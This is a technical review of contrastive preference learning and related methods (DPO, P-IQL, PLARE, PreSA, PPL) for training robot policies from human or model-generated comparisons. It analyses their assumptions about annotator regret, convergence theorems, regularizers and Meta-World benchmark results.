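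Contrastive preference learning is named after contrastive learning, a family of methods that train a network to score a positive example above negative ones. It also extends to an annotator's ranking of several clips, in which case the loss contrasts each clip with all those ranked below it.

#### DPO as the one-step case

Suppose each segment is a single action, both segments start in the same state, and the episode then ends. The optimal advantage is r(s,a) − V*(s), and V*(s) cancels between the two segments, so regret and summed reward predict the same preferences. If a penalty for diverging from a reference policy then replaces the entropy bonus, log π becomes log(π/π_ref), and the loss is the same as DPO's.

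Keeping this log ratio over many steps gives a multi-step DPO loss. It is the same formula as in token-by-token DPO, but it rests on a different assumption about annotators. When preferences follow summed reward, the formula is correct only if the starting values, the final values and the luck in the transitions cancel. Under the regret model, a segment's score is

Σ γᵗ A*(s_t,a_t) = Σ γᵗ r(s_t,a_t) − V*(s_0) + γᵏ V*(s_k) − luck,

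where "luck" is the sum of the differences between actual and expected next values. CPL therefore does not remove the troublesome terms by algebra. It assumes that annotators have already taken them into account.

In the two clips of the gripper, holding on to the handle has no regret and letting go has a regret of 0.6, ignoring entropy. Annotators who follow the regret model prefer the clip where the gripper holds on 65% of the time, so CPL learns to hold on, whereas the clips tied under DPO with summed reward. In the choice between a safe action and a gamble, CPL learns the correct policy if annotators judge the decision, but makes the same mistake as DPO if they judge the result.

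### Any policy's data, any transitions

Hejna and colleagues claim that CPL is fully off-policy and applies to arbitrary MDPs. The two parts of this claim rest on different steps.

CPL can use data from any policy because its regret model is based on A*(s,a), which depends on the task and its optimal policy, not on the policy that took the action. The loss is an average over recorded comparisons, so the learner needs no samples from the current policy, no probabilities from the behaviour policy and no importance weights. This works only if annotators also compare every action with optimal behaviour, regardless of which policy took it. Cho and colleagues, who doubt that the learner can ignore which policy acted, later reported weaker results for CPL.

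CPL can handle arbitrary transitions because the identity A* = α log π* holds separately in each state, and Q* already averages over the possible next states. No terms have to cancel between neighbouring steps, so transitions may be random, and clips may begin in different states and stop before the task is finished.

But the CPL loss contains no next states, so the policy can learn about an action's consequences only from the annotators' preferences. Suppose a certain grip holds at first but usually slips three seconds later. P-IQL can learn this from the recordings, including those that nobody has compared, and lower the grip's value. With CPL, an annotator who sees a clip that ends before the slip has to know that the slip is coming. If annotators think the grip is fine, CPL will train the policy to use it, even if a thousand uncompared recordings show it failing.

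### What the convergence theorem assumes

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model. When two segments differ only in their last action, the earlier terms cancel, so the rate at which annotators prefer one to the other gives the difference between the log-probabilities of the two final actions. Unlimited comparisons give this difference for every pair of actions in that state, and because the probabilities add up to 1, these differences determine the policy there. The learner can then work backwards to states that occur only earlier in a segment.

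The published proof instead removes actions one by one from the ends of segments. As written, it omits the discount on each removed action and so covers only γ = 1, but the argument from pairs of final actions also works with discounting. The learner has to know γ because it appears in the loss. Hejna and colleagues list this as a limitation because it would be hard to tell annotators how much weight to give later steps.

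In reward learning, comparisons of equally long clips can't determine whether a constant has been added to every reward. When fitting a policy, the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 also removes this ambiguity, because adding a nonzero constant to every log-probability would change the sum.

A second result is that CPL's policy is always optimal for some reward function, however few comparisons it has been trained on. This guarantees that the implied advantages are consistent with one another, which rules out the loops in the corridor, but it doesn't guarantee that they are correct. In the maximum-entropy setting, every policy π is optimal for the reward α log π(a|s). For example, a policy that usually drops the handle is optimal for a reward that favours dropping it.

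#### Two meanings of regret

The theorem uses the entropy-adjusted advantage, but the evidence that people judge by regret is about the ordinary advantage. In Knox and colleagues' delivery-van study, an optimal move had zero regret even when other moves were equally good. With the entropy adjustment, an action has zero regret only if the optimal policy always takes it.

Suppose one clip shows the only good action in its state, another shows one of ten equally good actions, and the prospects afterwards are equally good in both. Neither action is a mistake, so the ordinary regret model predicts a tie. With α = 1, the entropy-adjusted scores are 0 and log(1/10) = −2.3, which implies that annotators will choose the first clip 91% of the time. If they instead judge the clips equal, fitting the policy to their comparison pulls the probability of the only good action below what it should be.

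A smaller α reduces the difference. With α = 0.1, which Hejna and colleagues used for their simulated robot arm, the prediction falls to 56%. But the gap adds up over a segment, and 64 such steps would produce a score difference of almost 15, making the prediction nearly certain. This case is extreme, since most clips contain a mixture of states. It still shows that evidence for regret as a model of human preferences does not automatically support the quantity that CPL fits.

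### Why a finite dataset leaves the policy open

When there are few comparisons, many policies can fit them equally well. Suppose a state has three actions, a, b and c, and annotators have compared only a with b. One policy gives the three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Another gives them 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91. Both policies make a twice as probable as b, so with α = 1 they have the same loss, 0.405, on a comparison where annotators preferred a. But the second policy takes c 91% of the time, even though the data contain no information about c.

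The same thing happens on a larger scale. For a fixed set of comparisons, CPL is a logistic regression with one unknown log-probability for every state–action pair. Each comparison constrains only the difference between two sums of these log-probabilities, so ten thousand comparisons of 64-step clips provide only ten thousand constraints, even though they can involve 1.28 million recorded steps. Hejna and colleagues show that whenever the affected states each have an unrecorded action, the learner can shift probability to those actions without changing the loss. Offline DPO has the same weakness.

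#### The bias regularizer

Their remedy multiplies the sum for the rejected segment by a number λ between 0 and 1:

−log logistic( α Σ⁺ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t) − λ α Σ⁻ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t) ).

Hejna and colleagues adapted it from DPPO, the earlier method without a reward model. If the log-probabilities of both segments fall by the same amount, the drop in the first sum now outweighs the drop in the second, so the loss rises.

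| Policy (a, b, c) | Loss without regularizer | Loss with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.65 |
| 0.06, 0.03, 0.91 | 0.405 | 1.36 |

The regularizer breaks the tie in favour of the policy that takes recorded actions, but it biases the fit slightly, and the convergence theorem no longer applies exactly. For example, if a state has only two actions and annotators prefer the first 73% of the time, the unregularized policy takes it with probability 0.73 at α = 1, and the regularized one with probability about 0.75. The regularizer also has no direct effect in states that appear in no comparison, where the policy still depends on how the network generalizes.

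A robot arm chooses motor commands from a continuous range. In their simulated tasks, Hejna and colleagues used a policy that outputs one command m plus noise of fixed size, so log π(a|s) is, up to constants, −(m − a)². Suppose annotators compare a pull of strength 0.2 with one of strength 0.1 from the same state and choose the stronger. The unregularized score difference is proportional to

−(m − 0.2)² + (m − 0.1)² = 0.2m − 0.03,

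which grows with m without limit. A single comparison would therefore teach the arm to pull as hard as its motor allows. With λ = 0.5, the score is highest at m = 0.3. This is still outside the data, because the policy continues in the direction of the preference, but it stops after one more step of the same size. Moving past the recorded commands can let CPL outperform its data, and it can also break the gripper if 0.2 was already close to the limit.

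#### Starting from imitation

Before applying the CPL loss, Hejna and colleagues trained the policy to imitate all the compared segments, both preferred and rejected. This behaviour cloning starts the policy near the recorded actions. It can also use recordings without preference labels, although they used only the compared segments. In an October 2023 version of the paper, they wrote that pretraining tends to improve results. In the final version, they reported that it helped in some cases and hurt in others, and suggested that it helps most where unfamiliar actions do the most damage.

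They also tried two alternatives to the bias regularizer. One adds the imitation loss to the CPL loss throughout training, and the other uses the log ratio to an imitation-trained reference policy. The bias regularizer worked best in their experiments.

### Tests on a simulated robot arm

For their main experiments, Hejna and colleagues drew 64-step segments at random from 250-step episodes of six Meta-World tasks. The controllers that generated the episodes were supposed to succeed about half the time, but their success rates ranged from 16% at pressing a button to 60% at opening a drawer.

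To produce regret labels, they trained an expert on each task with soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy reinforcement learning algorithm, until it always succeeded. The expert had access to the true reward and the simulator. They then used its value estimates to compute each segment's regret in the deterministic form: the value at the start of the segment, minus the rewards within it and the value at its end. Several other ways of calculating regret are equivalent in theory but produced conflicting labels in practice. If regret labels computed from a trained expert are inconsistent, labels from human annotators probably will be too.

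They labelled the segments in two ways. The dense datasets contain 2,500 segments and a label for every pair, about 3.1 million comparisons in all. The sparse datasets contain 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, so each segment appears once. No group of annotators would label three million pairs, but if their answers never conflicted, about 25,000 well-chosen comparisons would be enough to rank all 2,500 segments.

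The simplest baseline was supervised fine-tuning, which imitated all the segments and then only the preferred ones. P-IQL learned a reward from the same comparisons. Another baseline imitated the 10% of episodes with the highest true return. The table gives success rates in percent from the October 2023 version, with averages over the six tasks added. "State" means the policy received the positions of the arm and the objects, and "image" means it received 64 × 64 pixel images.

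| Data | Method | Bin picking | Button press | Door open | Drawer open | Plate slide | Sweep into | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, dense | Fine-tuning | 66.9 | 21.6 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 51.3 |
| | P-IQL | 70.6 | 16.2 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 49.6 | 60.6 | 56.2 |
| | CPL | 80.0 | 24.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 61.1 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
| State, sparse | Fine-tuning | 67.0 | 21.4 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 41.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
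| | P-IQL | 75.0 | 19.5 | 79.0 | 76.2 | 55.5 | 73.4 | 63.1 |
| | CPL | 83.2 | 29.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 56.4 | 81.2 | 67.9 |
| Image, dense | Fine-tuning | 74.7 | 20.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 44.5 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| | P-IQL | 83.7 | 22.1 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 51.2 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| | CPL | 80.0 | 27.5 | 73.6 | 80.3 | 57.3 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| Image, sparse | Fine-tuning | 71.5 | 22.3 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 41.3 | 55.8 | 53.9 |
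| | P-IQL | 80.0 | 27.2 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 54.8 | 72.5 | 64.9 |
| | CPL | 78.5 | 31.3 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 65.4 |

CPL's advantage was clearest with dense comparisons and state observations, where it beat P-IQL by 8 to 13 points on every task. The advantage disappeared with images and sparse comparisons, where the averages differed by half a point and P-IQL was ahead on four tasks. Hejna and colleagues attribute P-IQL's improvement with images to random shifts applied during training, which seem to help it learn better values. Imitating the best 10% of episodes averaged only 48%, so CPL did more than copy the most successful episodes.

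CPL was also smaller and faster to train than P-IQL. When learning from images, it had 2.1 million parameters to P-IQL's 9.6 million, and 200,000 training steps on one graphics card took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 hours for P-IQL. But each CPL update processes whole segments, so long segments need a lot of memory.

Hejna and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, which optimized a learned reward with a KL penalty and collected 3.84 million additional simulator steps. Even with this extra data, PPO did not consistently beat CPL. They found PPO very sensitive to the size of the penalty, so better tuning might have improved its results.

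In another experiment, they kept 5,000 segments and increased the number of comparisons per segment. CPL improved on every task except sliding a plate, while P-IQL sometimes got worse. On the door-opening task, the reward model's loss rose from near zero with two comparisons per segment to about 0.16 with sixteen, so it no longer fitted its labels well. They had tuned all the methods on 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings. P-IQL might have kept up if its reward model had been trained for longer, but having to retune it is a drawback of the two-stage method.

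The scores are also somewhat optimistic for all methods, because each is the highest point of a learning curve averaged over neighbouring checkpoints and three or four training runs. Finding that point requires running the policy repeatedly during training, which the offline setting rules out. Hejna and colleagues chose this measure because supervised methods such as CPL overfit quickly and offline reinforcement learning does not.

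#### Did the labels favour CPL?

The comparison with P-IQL may favor CPL because the labels came from the preference model that CPL assumes. P-IQL fits its reward model to the same labels, but that model assumes preferences depend on summed reward.

Hejna and colleagues reply that regret labels should help P-IQL too. The reward that best fits these labels is the optimal advantage, and Hejna and colleagues prove that using it as the reward preserves the optimal policy in the maximum-entropy setting, as Knox and colleagues had found in the ordinary setting. Using the optimal advantage as the reward also makes P-IQL's second stage easier.

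This is a good answer to the objection that the labels put P-IQL at a disadvantage, though it applies fully only when the learned advantage has no errors. P-IQL's reward network does not have to satisfy the constraint on advantages, and a constant error in every step can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. CPL avoids this by construction. The reply also does not show how well CPL works when labels do not follow regret. Testing that would require labeling the same recordings by summed reward or having people label them.

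The experiments also leave the claim about arbitrary MDPs largely untested. Hejna and colleagues made the goal visible to the policy so that rewards would not appear random, and removed the arm's movement history from the state to bring the tasks closer to an MDP. The formula they used to generate labels assumes deterministic transitions. Nothing in these tasks resembles the gamble, where judging by regret and judging by results lead to opposite preferences.

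### With human labels

To test CPL on human preferences, Hejna and colleagues used the hopping and walking datasets from the Preference Transformer study, with 100 comparisons for each expert dataset and 500 for each replay dataset. This was too little data for CPL alone, so they first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer. They then used its predictions to label many more pairs and trained a policy on those pairs with CPL.

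The extra network scores entire segments and cannot identify which step was good, so it is not a reward model. But the procedure reintroduces a learned model of the annotator between the labels and the policy, which can make mistakes on pairs unlike those that people compared.

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
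| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL did much better than the other methods on the hopper's expert dataset and much worse on the walker's replay dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walker labels do not follow regret. They learned from the researchers who collected the labels that one person had made them by applying rules planned in advance. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it only after seeing the result and did not check whether regret predicts those labels poorly.

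In Hejna and Sadigh's experiments, a reward built from random combinations of the robot's measurements did almost as well as the real methods on the walker's expert dataset, so a high score there is weak evidence that a method learned much from people. The same reward failed on the replay dataset, so that dataset is a much better test of preference learning, and it is where CPL did worst. P-IQL's scores also vary between studies. On the hopper's expert dataset, it reached 103.0 in the earlier experiments and 88.6 in the CPL experiments, where Hejna and colleagues turned off its data augmentation.

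### Labels from a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can label preferences in place of human annotators. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini to compare clips from the CPL recordings on four of the six tasks. Gemini received the first, middle and last frame of each clip and a short description of the task, such as "to open the drawer". It first described and compared the clips, and a second query turned its answer into a label. Ten thousand comparisons took about ten hours. The method, called PLARE, then trained the policy on these labels with the CPL loss.

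Gemini's labels agreed with the true labels about 70% of the time on three tasks and 81% of the time on a plate-sliding task. The main comparison was with RL-VLM-F, which fits a reward model to the same labels and, in this test, used IQL to train a policy on the learned reward.

| Method | Drawer open | Sweep into | Plate slide | Door open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 61.5 | 49.3 | 39.1 | 57.5 | 51.9 |
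| RL-VLM-F | 67.4 | 65.1 | 49.0 | 65.2 | 61.7 |
| PLARE | 84.9 | 65.5 | 58.7 | 70.9 | 70.0 |
| CPL with true labels | 87.0 | 84.0 | 57.0 | 85.0 | 78.3 |

PLARE improved on imitation by about two thirds as much as CPL did with correct labels. CPL tolerates errors of this size if they are random, because when 30% of the labels on a pair are wrong, the best fit still gives the better clip a probability of 0.7. Systematic errors are more dangerous because more labels reinforce them. On sweeping a puck into a hole, PLARE scored nearly 19 points below CPL with correct labels, and three still frames may not show how well the sweep is going.

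Luu and colleagues report results at the best dropout rate for each task (dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to limit overfitting). This raises PLARE's scores a little, but the method still averages 68.7 with the same standard rate on every task. They also found that leaving out the pairs Gemini labeled equal improved results, which suggests that many of those labels reflected uncertainty rather than a real tie. When they ran CPL with true labels, using the same code and data as Hejna and colleagues, the success rates on these four tasks were slightly higher than those originally reported.

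They also tested PLARE on a physical arm that had to pick up a banana and open a drawer. They recorded 100 episodes by steering the arm from a keyboard, of which about 60% were successful, and Gemini made 1,000 comparisons. PLARE had the highest success rate on both tasks, but each method had only ten attempts per task. This setup resembles the laboratory with a store of mediocre recordings, except that no person had to compare the clips.

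### Adding a safety limit

A single preference may combine several judgements. One person may prefer a clip because the robot arm opens the drawer faster, while another may reject it because the arm passes too close to someone's hand. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) separate these judgements by asking which clip does the task better and whether each clip is safe. Their method, PreSA, trains a policy on both kinds of label without learning a reward or cost function.

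For the comparisons, it uses the CPL loss with a reference policy. For safety, it gives each segment the score

u(σ) = β Σ γᵗ log[π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)] − z,

where z is the average of the first term over the dataset. It treats logistic(u) as the probability that the segment is safe. The policy must then assign the correct safety labels an average probability of at least δ, for instance 0.95, while fitting the preferences as well as it can. A multiplier raises the weight of the safety labels during training whenever the policy falls short of δ. In effect, the policy makes safe segments more probable and unsafe ones less probable, even if annotators preferred the unsafe ones.

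With synthetic labels, PreSA stayed within the cost limit on 14 of the 17 simulated tasks that Gong and colleagues report in detail. It often earned lower reward than less cautious methods. When the task was to fly a drone in a circle, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, with a limit of 1, and the reward from 0.60 to 0.54.

Gong and colleagues prove that safety scores on a large dataset are close to those on new segments, and conclude that a policy that scores well will stay safe when deployed. This does not follow, because the new segments in the proof come from the same source as the recorded ones. Once deployed, the policy chooses its own actions and may reach states that the old controllers never visited. The score measures how well the policy's probabilities separate safe recorded segments from unsafe ones, which is only indirect evidence of what the policy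 will do in those states.

Their synthetic preferences also follow summed reward, although the CPL loss assumes that preferences follow regret. They argue that the optimal advantage is a reshaped reward with the same optimal policy. That justifies training on the advantage as a reward, but summed reward and summed advantage can still give different preference labels, especially when clips begin or end in states of different value.

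A smaller experiment used human labels for two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Gong and colleagues trained CPL on overall preferences that combined safety and progress. Human evaluators, who did not know which method produced each drive, judged 85% of PreSA's drives safe and 77% of CPL's, and rated PreSA slightly higher for completing the task. Asking about safety separately seems to help, but the gap amounts to a handful of drives, since each method was tested on ten drives for each of three training runs.

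## Data from several policies: whether the learner must know who acted

CPL can learn from data collected by any policy, but only if annotators compare each action with the best possible behaviour, regardless of which policy took it. Cho and colleagues doubt that annotators do this, so their method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), records which policy produced each segment.

Cho and colleagues assume that annotators respond to what followed an action, which depends partly on luck and partly on how the behaviour policy continued. A learner that ignores the behaviour policy will therefore attribute the effects of that policy's weakness to randomness in the environment. They call this error likelihood mismatch, because the learner assigns the wrong probabilities to the recorded sequences.

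### A good position and a weak controller

Their example has two states. A weak policy scores 10 from the second state and does worse from the first, so its recordings make the second state look better. The first state is the better one, since the optimal policy scores 20 from it. A learner that is told which policy made each recording can keep these results apart. Without that information, the data show the first state leading to a good result in one recording and a poor one in another, and the learner may treat the difference as chance.

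To complete the example, suppose the weak policy scores 0 from the first state and the optimal policy scores 10 from the second. If the weak policy made three quarters of the recordings, the first state averages 5 and the second 10, so a learner that compares averages picks the wrong state. If the weak policy made only a quarter, the averages are 15 and 10, and the learner picks the correct state. With these numbers, pooling the recordings reverses the order only when more than half come from the weak policy.

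However, the recordings also show what each policy did after reaching the first state. The weak policy reached a good position and then made a mistake. IQL learns a separate value for each recorded action, so it can attribute the mistake to the action that caused it. The transition probabilities are also the same whichever policy acts. A learner therefore confuses a policy's weakness with chance only if it ignores the later actions, or if the annotators' judgments of the first action already reflect later mistakes.

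### Two quantities called regret

Knox and colleagues define regret as V*(s) − Q*(s,a), where later actions follow the optimal policy. Cho and colleagues use the behaviour-policy regret, V*(s) − Qπ(s,a), where later actions follow the behaviour policy π.

Suppose the gripper has a good hold on the handle, and the best controller would open the drawer from here with probability 0.9. The recorded controller will hold on for ten steps and then let go, which lowers the chance of success to 0.3 even if every later action is optimal. Holding on is the right action, so its regret is 0, but its behaviour-policy regret is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 because this controller will later let go.

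The difference grows over a whole segment. Without discounting, the ordinary regret of the ten good steps and the mistake is 0.6. The behaviour-policy regret is 0.6 at each of the eleven steps, or 6.6 in total, because the regret at each earlier step includes the later mistake. If the segment ends just before the controller lets go, its ordinary regret is 0 and its behaviour-policy regret is 6, although it contains no mistake.

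Cho and colleagues criticize CPL for treating negative regret and the optimal advantage as equivalent. The two are equivalent under Knox and colleagues' definition, so this is a disagreement about how people judge, not an algebraic error in CPL. Cho and colleagues also write that CPL implicitly treats every trajectory as if the optimal policy had generated it. This is misleading, because Q* assumes optimal behaviour only after the action in question. The action itself can be arbitrarily bad, and the worse it is, the lower its advantage.

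### Do annotators care who acted?

If people judge each action by its optimal advantage, the behaviour policy affects which clips are in the dataset but does not appear in the preference model, so there is no mismatch.

This also resolves the two-state example. Suppose an arm chooses between the two states at the start. Moving to the second state has a regret of 10, because the best result from there is 10 instead of 20. The weak policy moves to the first state, which has no regret, and then makes mistakes with a total regret of 20. Annotators will prefer a clip that moves to the second state and does well there over the weak policy's clip. CPL can fit this preference and still learn to move to the first state, since each action has its own term in the loss.

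The premise is more plausible when annotators know the controller. A chess coach may think a sacrifice is the best move on the board but a bad idea for a beginner, who will not find the follow-up. Someone who has watched a controller repeatedly drop the handle may mark down a clip that ends with a firm grip, because they expect the controller to drop it again. Annotators who see only short, anonymous clips would have to guess how the controller would continue.

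Researchers could test this by showing two groups of people the same pairs of clips, all ending before the outcome. They would tell one group that a reliable controller made a given clip, and the other that an unreliable one did. The behaviour policy belongs in the preference model only if the second group chooses that clip less often. Researchers could also collect human labels for clips from known controllers in a task with known rewards, and check which form of regret predicts the labels better, much as in the delivery-van study.

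Even annotators who judge results instead of decisions may not judge by Qπ, because they see at most one continuation, while Qπ averages over everything the controller might have done next.

### How PPL brings in the behaviour policy

The behaviour-policy regret contains Qπ, which depends on an unknown reward function. To train a policy directly, Cho and colleagues have to express the regret in terms of policies alone. They do this in the maximum-entropy setting, where Q*(s,a) = V*(s) + α log π*(a|s).

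Suppose π chooses one action in state s and the optimal policy takes over afterwards. Including the entropy bonus, the expected return is the average over π's actions of

Q*(s,a) − α log π(a|s) = V*(s) + α log π*(a|s) − α log π(a|s).

This average equals V*(s) minus α times the KL divergence of π from π* in that state. If the optimal policy holds on to the handle with probability 0.9 and the weak one with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.51, so with α = 1 the weak policy loses 0.51 on average, relative to V*(s), each time it faces this choice.

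If π keeps acting, it pays this cost in every state it visits. Adding up the costs after the first action gives the policy deviation theorem:

Q*(s,a) − Qπ(s,a) = α D(s,a), with D(s,a) = E_π[ Σ γˡ KL( π(·|s_l) ‖ π*(·|s_l) ) ],

where the sum starts at l = 1, the first state after the action. Cho and colleagues prove it by showing that both sides satisfy an equation with only one solution. The expectation covers random transitions, so the theorem isn't limited to deterministic tasks, and it needs no reference policy.

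The negated behaviour-policy regret is then

Qπ(s,a) − V*(s) = α [ log π*(a|s) − D(s,a) ].

The first term is CPL's score. PPL adds the second term, replaces π* with the policy being trained, and fits the result to the comparisons with the usual logistic loss. The new term pulls the learned policy towards the controller that made the chosen segment and pushes it away from the controller that made the rejected one. Cho and colleagues call this contrastive KL regularization.

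They also show that training the policy only on preferred segments, with the negated behaviour-policy regret as its reward and an entropy bonus, reduces to imitating the controllers that generated those segments. They guarantee convergence to the optimal policy when all of those controllers are optimal, which they acknowledge is rare in practice. CPL's convergence theorem does not require optimal controllers, but it assumes that labels follow ordinary regret.

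#### Estimating the new term from a recording

Computing D exactly would require running the old controller again from every recorded step. PPL instead treats the rest of the recorded segment as a single sample of what the controller does, and looks only L steps ahead:

D(s_t,a_t) ≈ (1/L) Σ log[ π_b(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l}) / π(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l}) ],

where l runs from 1 to L, π_b is the behaviour policy and π the policy in training. With L = 0 there is no look-ahead and PPL reduces to CPL. The estimate is an average, while the theorem has a discounted sum, so a controller that makes many future mistakes is penalized much less than the theorem requires.

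The policy label plays a small role in this formula. The probabilities π_b are fixed numbers, so they shift the predicted preference for a comparison, which changes how strongly it affects training. The other terms are log-probabilities that CPL also uses. In PPL, each action's log-probability counts once with weight 1 and again with weight 1/L for each of up to L preceding steps. If the sum stops at the end of the segment, step j (counting from 0) has a total weight of 1 + min(j,L)/L. With L = 10, this is 1 for the first action, 1.5 for the sixth and 2 from the eleventh onwards. For most of a 64-step segment, PPL is therefore CPL with α doubled, plus an offset for each comparison.

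In an appendix, Cho and colleagues write the score with the full KL divergence in each recorded state, which makes the label contribute more. For a robot policy that outputs a command plus noise of fixed size, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between the two policies' intended commands. The learner therefore gets the old controller's intended command without the noise added to it.

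When the behaviour policy is unknown, PPL can use pseudo-labels, which assume that a deterministic controller took exactly the recorded actions. The behaviour policy term then disappears from the score, leaving CPL with the weights above. This version of PPL uses no information that CPL lacks. A laboratory that still has its old controllers can do better by storing the probability of each action with the recording.

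### Results on recordings from two controllers

Cho and colleagues used the same six Meta-World tasks as the CPL study, with two sets of recordings. The first came from controllers that succeeded about half the time. The second combined these with recordings from controllers that succeeded about 20% of the time. They tested each set with dense and sparse comparisons. The table shows average success rates over the six tasks, in percent.

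| Recordings | Fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| One policy, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL's largest lead was on bin picking. With mixed, sparse data it succeeded 83.8% of the time, compared with 48.0% for P-IQL and 18.0% for CPL. Without this task, PPL's average lead over P-IQL on mixed, sparse data falls from about 8 points to 3. PPL has the highest mean in only 14 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, although Cho and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms the other methods. P-IQL leads in nine and fine-tuning in one. However, PPL uses about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL.

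On the door-opening task, PPL earned the highest return but had a fairly low success rate. Cho and colleagues attribute this to an imprecise reward function, which a policy can exploit without opening the door properly. PPL also did better with sparse data than with dense data, and they suggest that it benefits from data that covers more of the state space. P-IQL's averages show the same pattern, although they report that only PPL improved.

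On sparse data, adding the weaker controller's recordings lowered PPL's score by less than 6 points and the other three methods' scores by about 11 each. On dense data, PPL and P-IQL both lost between 10 and 11 points, while fine-tuning and CPL lost about 16. Mixing therefore hurt CPL and fine-tuning about equally. If likelihood mismatch were CPL's main problem, one would expect mixing to hurt CPL much more than fine-tuning, which has no preference model.

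#### What did the policy labels contribute?

Cho and colleagues computed the labels in these experiments from an expert's value estimates, as in the CPL study, rather than collecting them from people. The behaviour policy did not enter the calculation. To the extent that the estimates were accurate, the preferences followed ordinary regret, which is what CPL assumes and PPL does not. PPL's better scores are therefore not evidence that annotators judge by behaviour-policy regret, and its correction for mismatch cannot explain them.

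In the pseudo-label experiment, replacing the true policy labels with pseudo-labels lowered PPL's performance only slightly on recordings from one policy, so PPL must have kept most of its 17- to 21-point lead over CPL on this kind of data. Because PPL with pseudo-labels has the same information as CPL, most of that lead must come from how PPL weights the steps or from some other difference in training. Running CPL with α doubled would be an easy way to check whether the change in α explains the lead. It may not explain all of it, because Hejna and colleagues found that CPL worked reasonably well at every α they tried on the drawer-opening task.

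On mixed recordings, pseudo-labels did substantially worse than true labels, which is the study's best evidence that knowing the policy helps. The reason is unclear, because a true label may help by revealing which clips came from the better controller or by revealing each controller's action before noise was added. Giving PPL the wrong controller's label for each clip, or giving CPL the same extra information in another form, would help separate these explanations.

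### Why CPL did worse than in its own study

CPL clearly beat fine-tuning in Hejna and colleagues' experiments, but on average it did worse than fine-tuning on each of Cho and colleagues' four datasets. On bin picking with dense data from one policy, CPL succeeded 22.7% of the time in Cho and colleagues' experiments, compared with 80.0% in Hejna and colleagues' experiments.

An implementation error is an unlikely explanation, because Cho and colleagues ran the official CPL code on the original data and came close to the published scores on most tasks. They also ran PPL on the same data.

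| Original CPL data | CPL, as published | CPL, rerun | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 66.6 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| Sparse | 67.9 | 61.9 | 63.1 |

PPL's advantage on these recordings was only about one point, although they also came from mediocre controllers. If ignoring the behaviour policy seriously hurt performance, CPL should have performed worse here too. Something about the new datasets or the training settings must have caused most of the gap.

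One difference is that the CPL code cut off each episode once the task was complete, so that successful steps would not dominate the segments, while Cho and colleagues kept the full episodes. Many of their clips may therefore show an arm that has already finished the task. Little can go wrong in such a clip, so its regret is close to zero and it tends to be preferred to a clip of an arm still struggling with the drawer. CPL would then learn to favour whatever the arm does after finishing over the movements needed to finish. This explanation fits the results, but no one seems to have tested it.

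The labels also differ. Hejna and colleagues added all the old recordings to the expert's training data to make its value estimates accurate in the states the weak controllers had visited. Cho and colleagues skipped this step and acknowledge that their labels may be noisier. For example, if the expert's training data contains few dropped objects, its value estimates may be inaccurate after a drop. Such errors are systematic, so more comparisons will not average them out.

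The studies also trained their policies differently. The CPL study used policy networks with two layers of 512 units and a dropout rate of 0.25, which Hejna and colleagues found helpful for all methods. Cho and colleagues used layers of 256 units and no dropout, except when they reran CPL on the original data. Finally, the recordings differ in quality. The original button-pressing controller succeeded only 16% of the time, so CPL's higher score on the new button-pressing data (64.3%, up from 24.5%) doesn't mean it learned better there.

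All the methods in the new experiments trained on the same labels, so PPL seems to handle this combination of noisy labels and uncut episodes better. That could be useful in a laboratory with similar data. Finding out which change harmed CPL would require restoring the original cutting, labelling and network settings one at a time.

### Online training and other tests

In online training, the learner knows the behaviour policy because it has just run that policy. Cho and colleagues compared online PPL with PEBBLE, which learns a reward model from comparisons and pretrains its policy by exploring without rewards. PPL started from scratch and received the same number of comparisons. Each comparison paired a segment from the newest policy with one from a randomly chosen recent policy.

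Across five Meta-World tasks, PPL performed about as well as PEBBLE with 9% as many parameters. PPL improved with more comparisons and was sensitive to how they were chosen. The experiment did not include an online run of CPL, so it does not show whether the policy labels helped.

No independent replication of PPL's results on mixed data seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest is *PAWS* (2026), which introduces a method that learns an advantage function from comparisons. Each of its datasets contains equal numbers of samples from four policies that range from poor to good. Its baselines include P-IQL, CPL, inverse preference learning and a version of CPL with a KL term that the paper describes as related to PPL.

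This design covers a wider range of controllers than Cho and colleagues' mixtures, but it does not test their premise either. The labels in *PAWS* are based on the probabilities that the best of the policies assigns to the recorded actions. This is CPL's preference model, with the best available policy in place of the optimal one, and it ignores which policy acted. The experiment can show which method works best on mixed recordings, but not whether human annotators take the controller into account.

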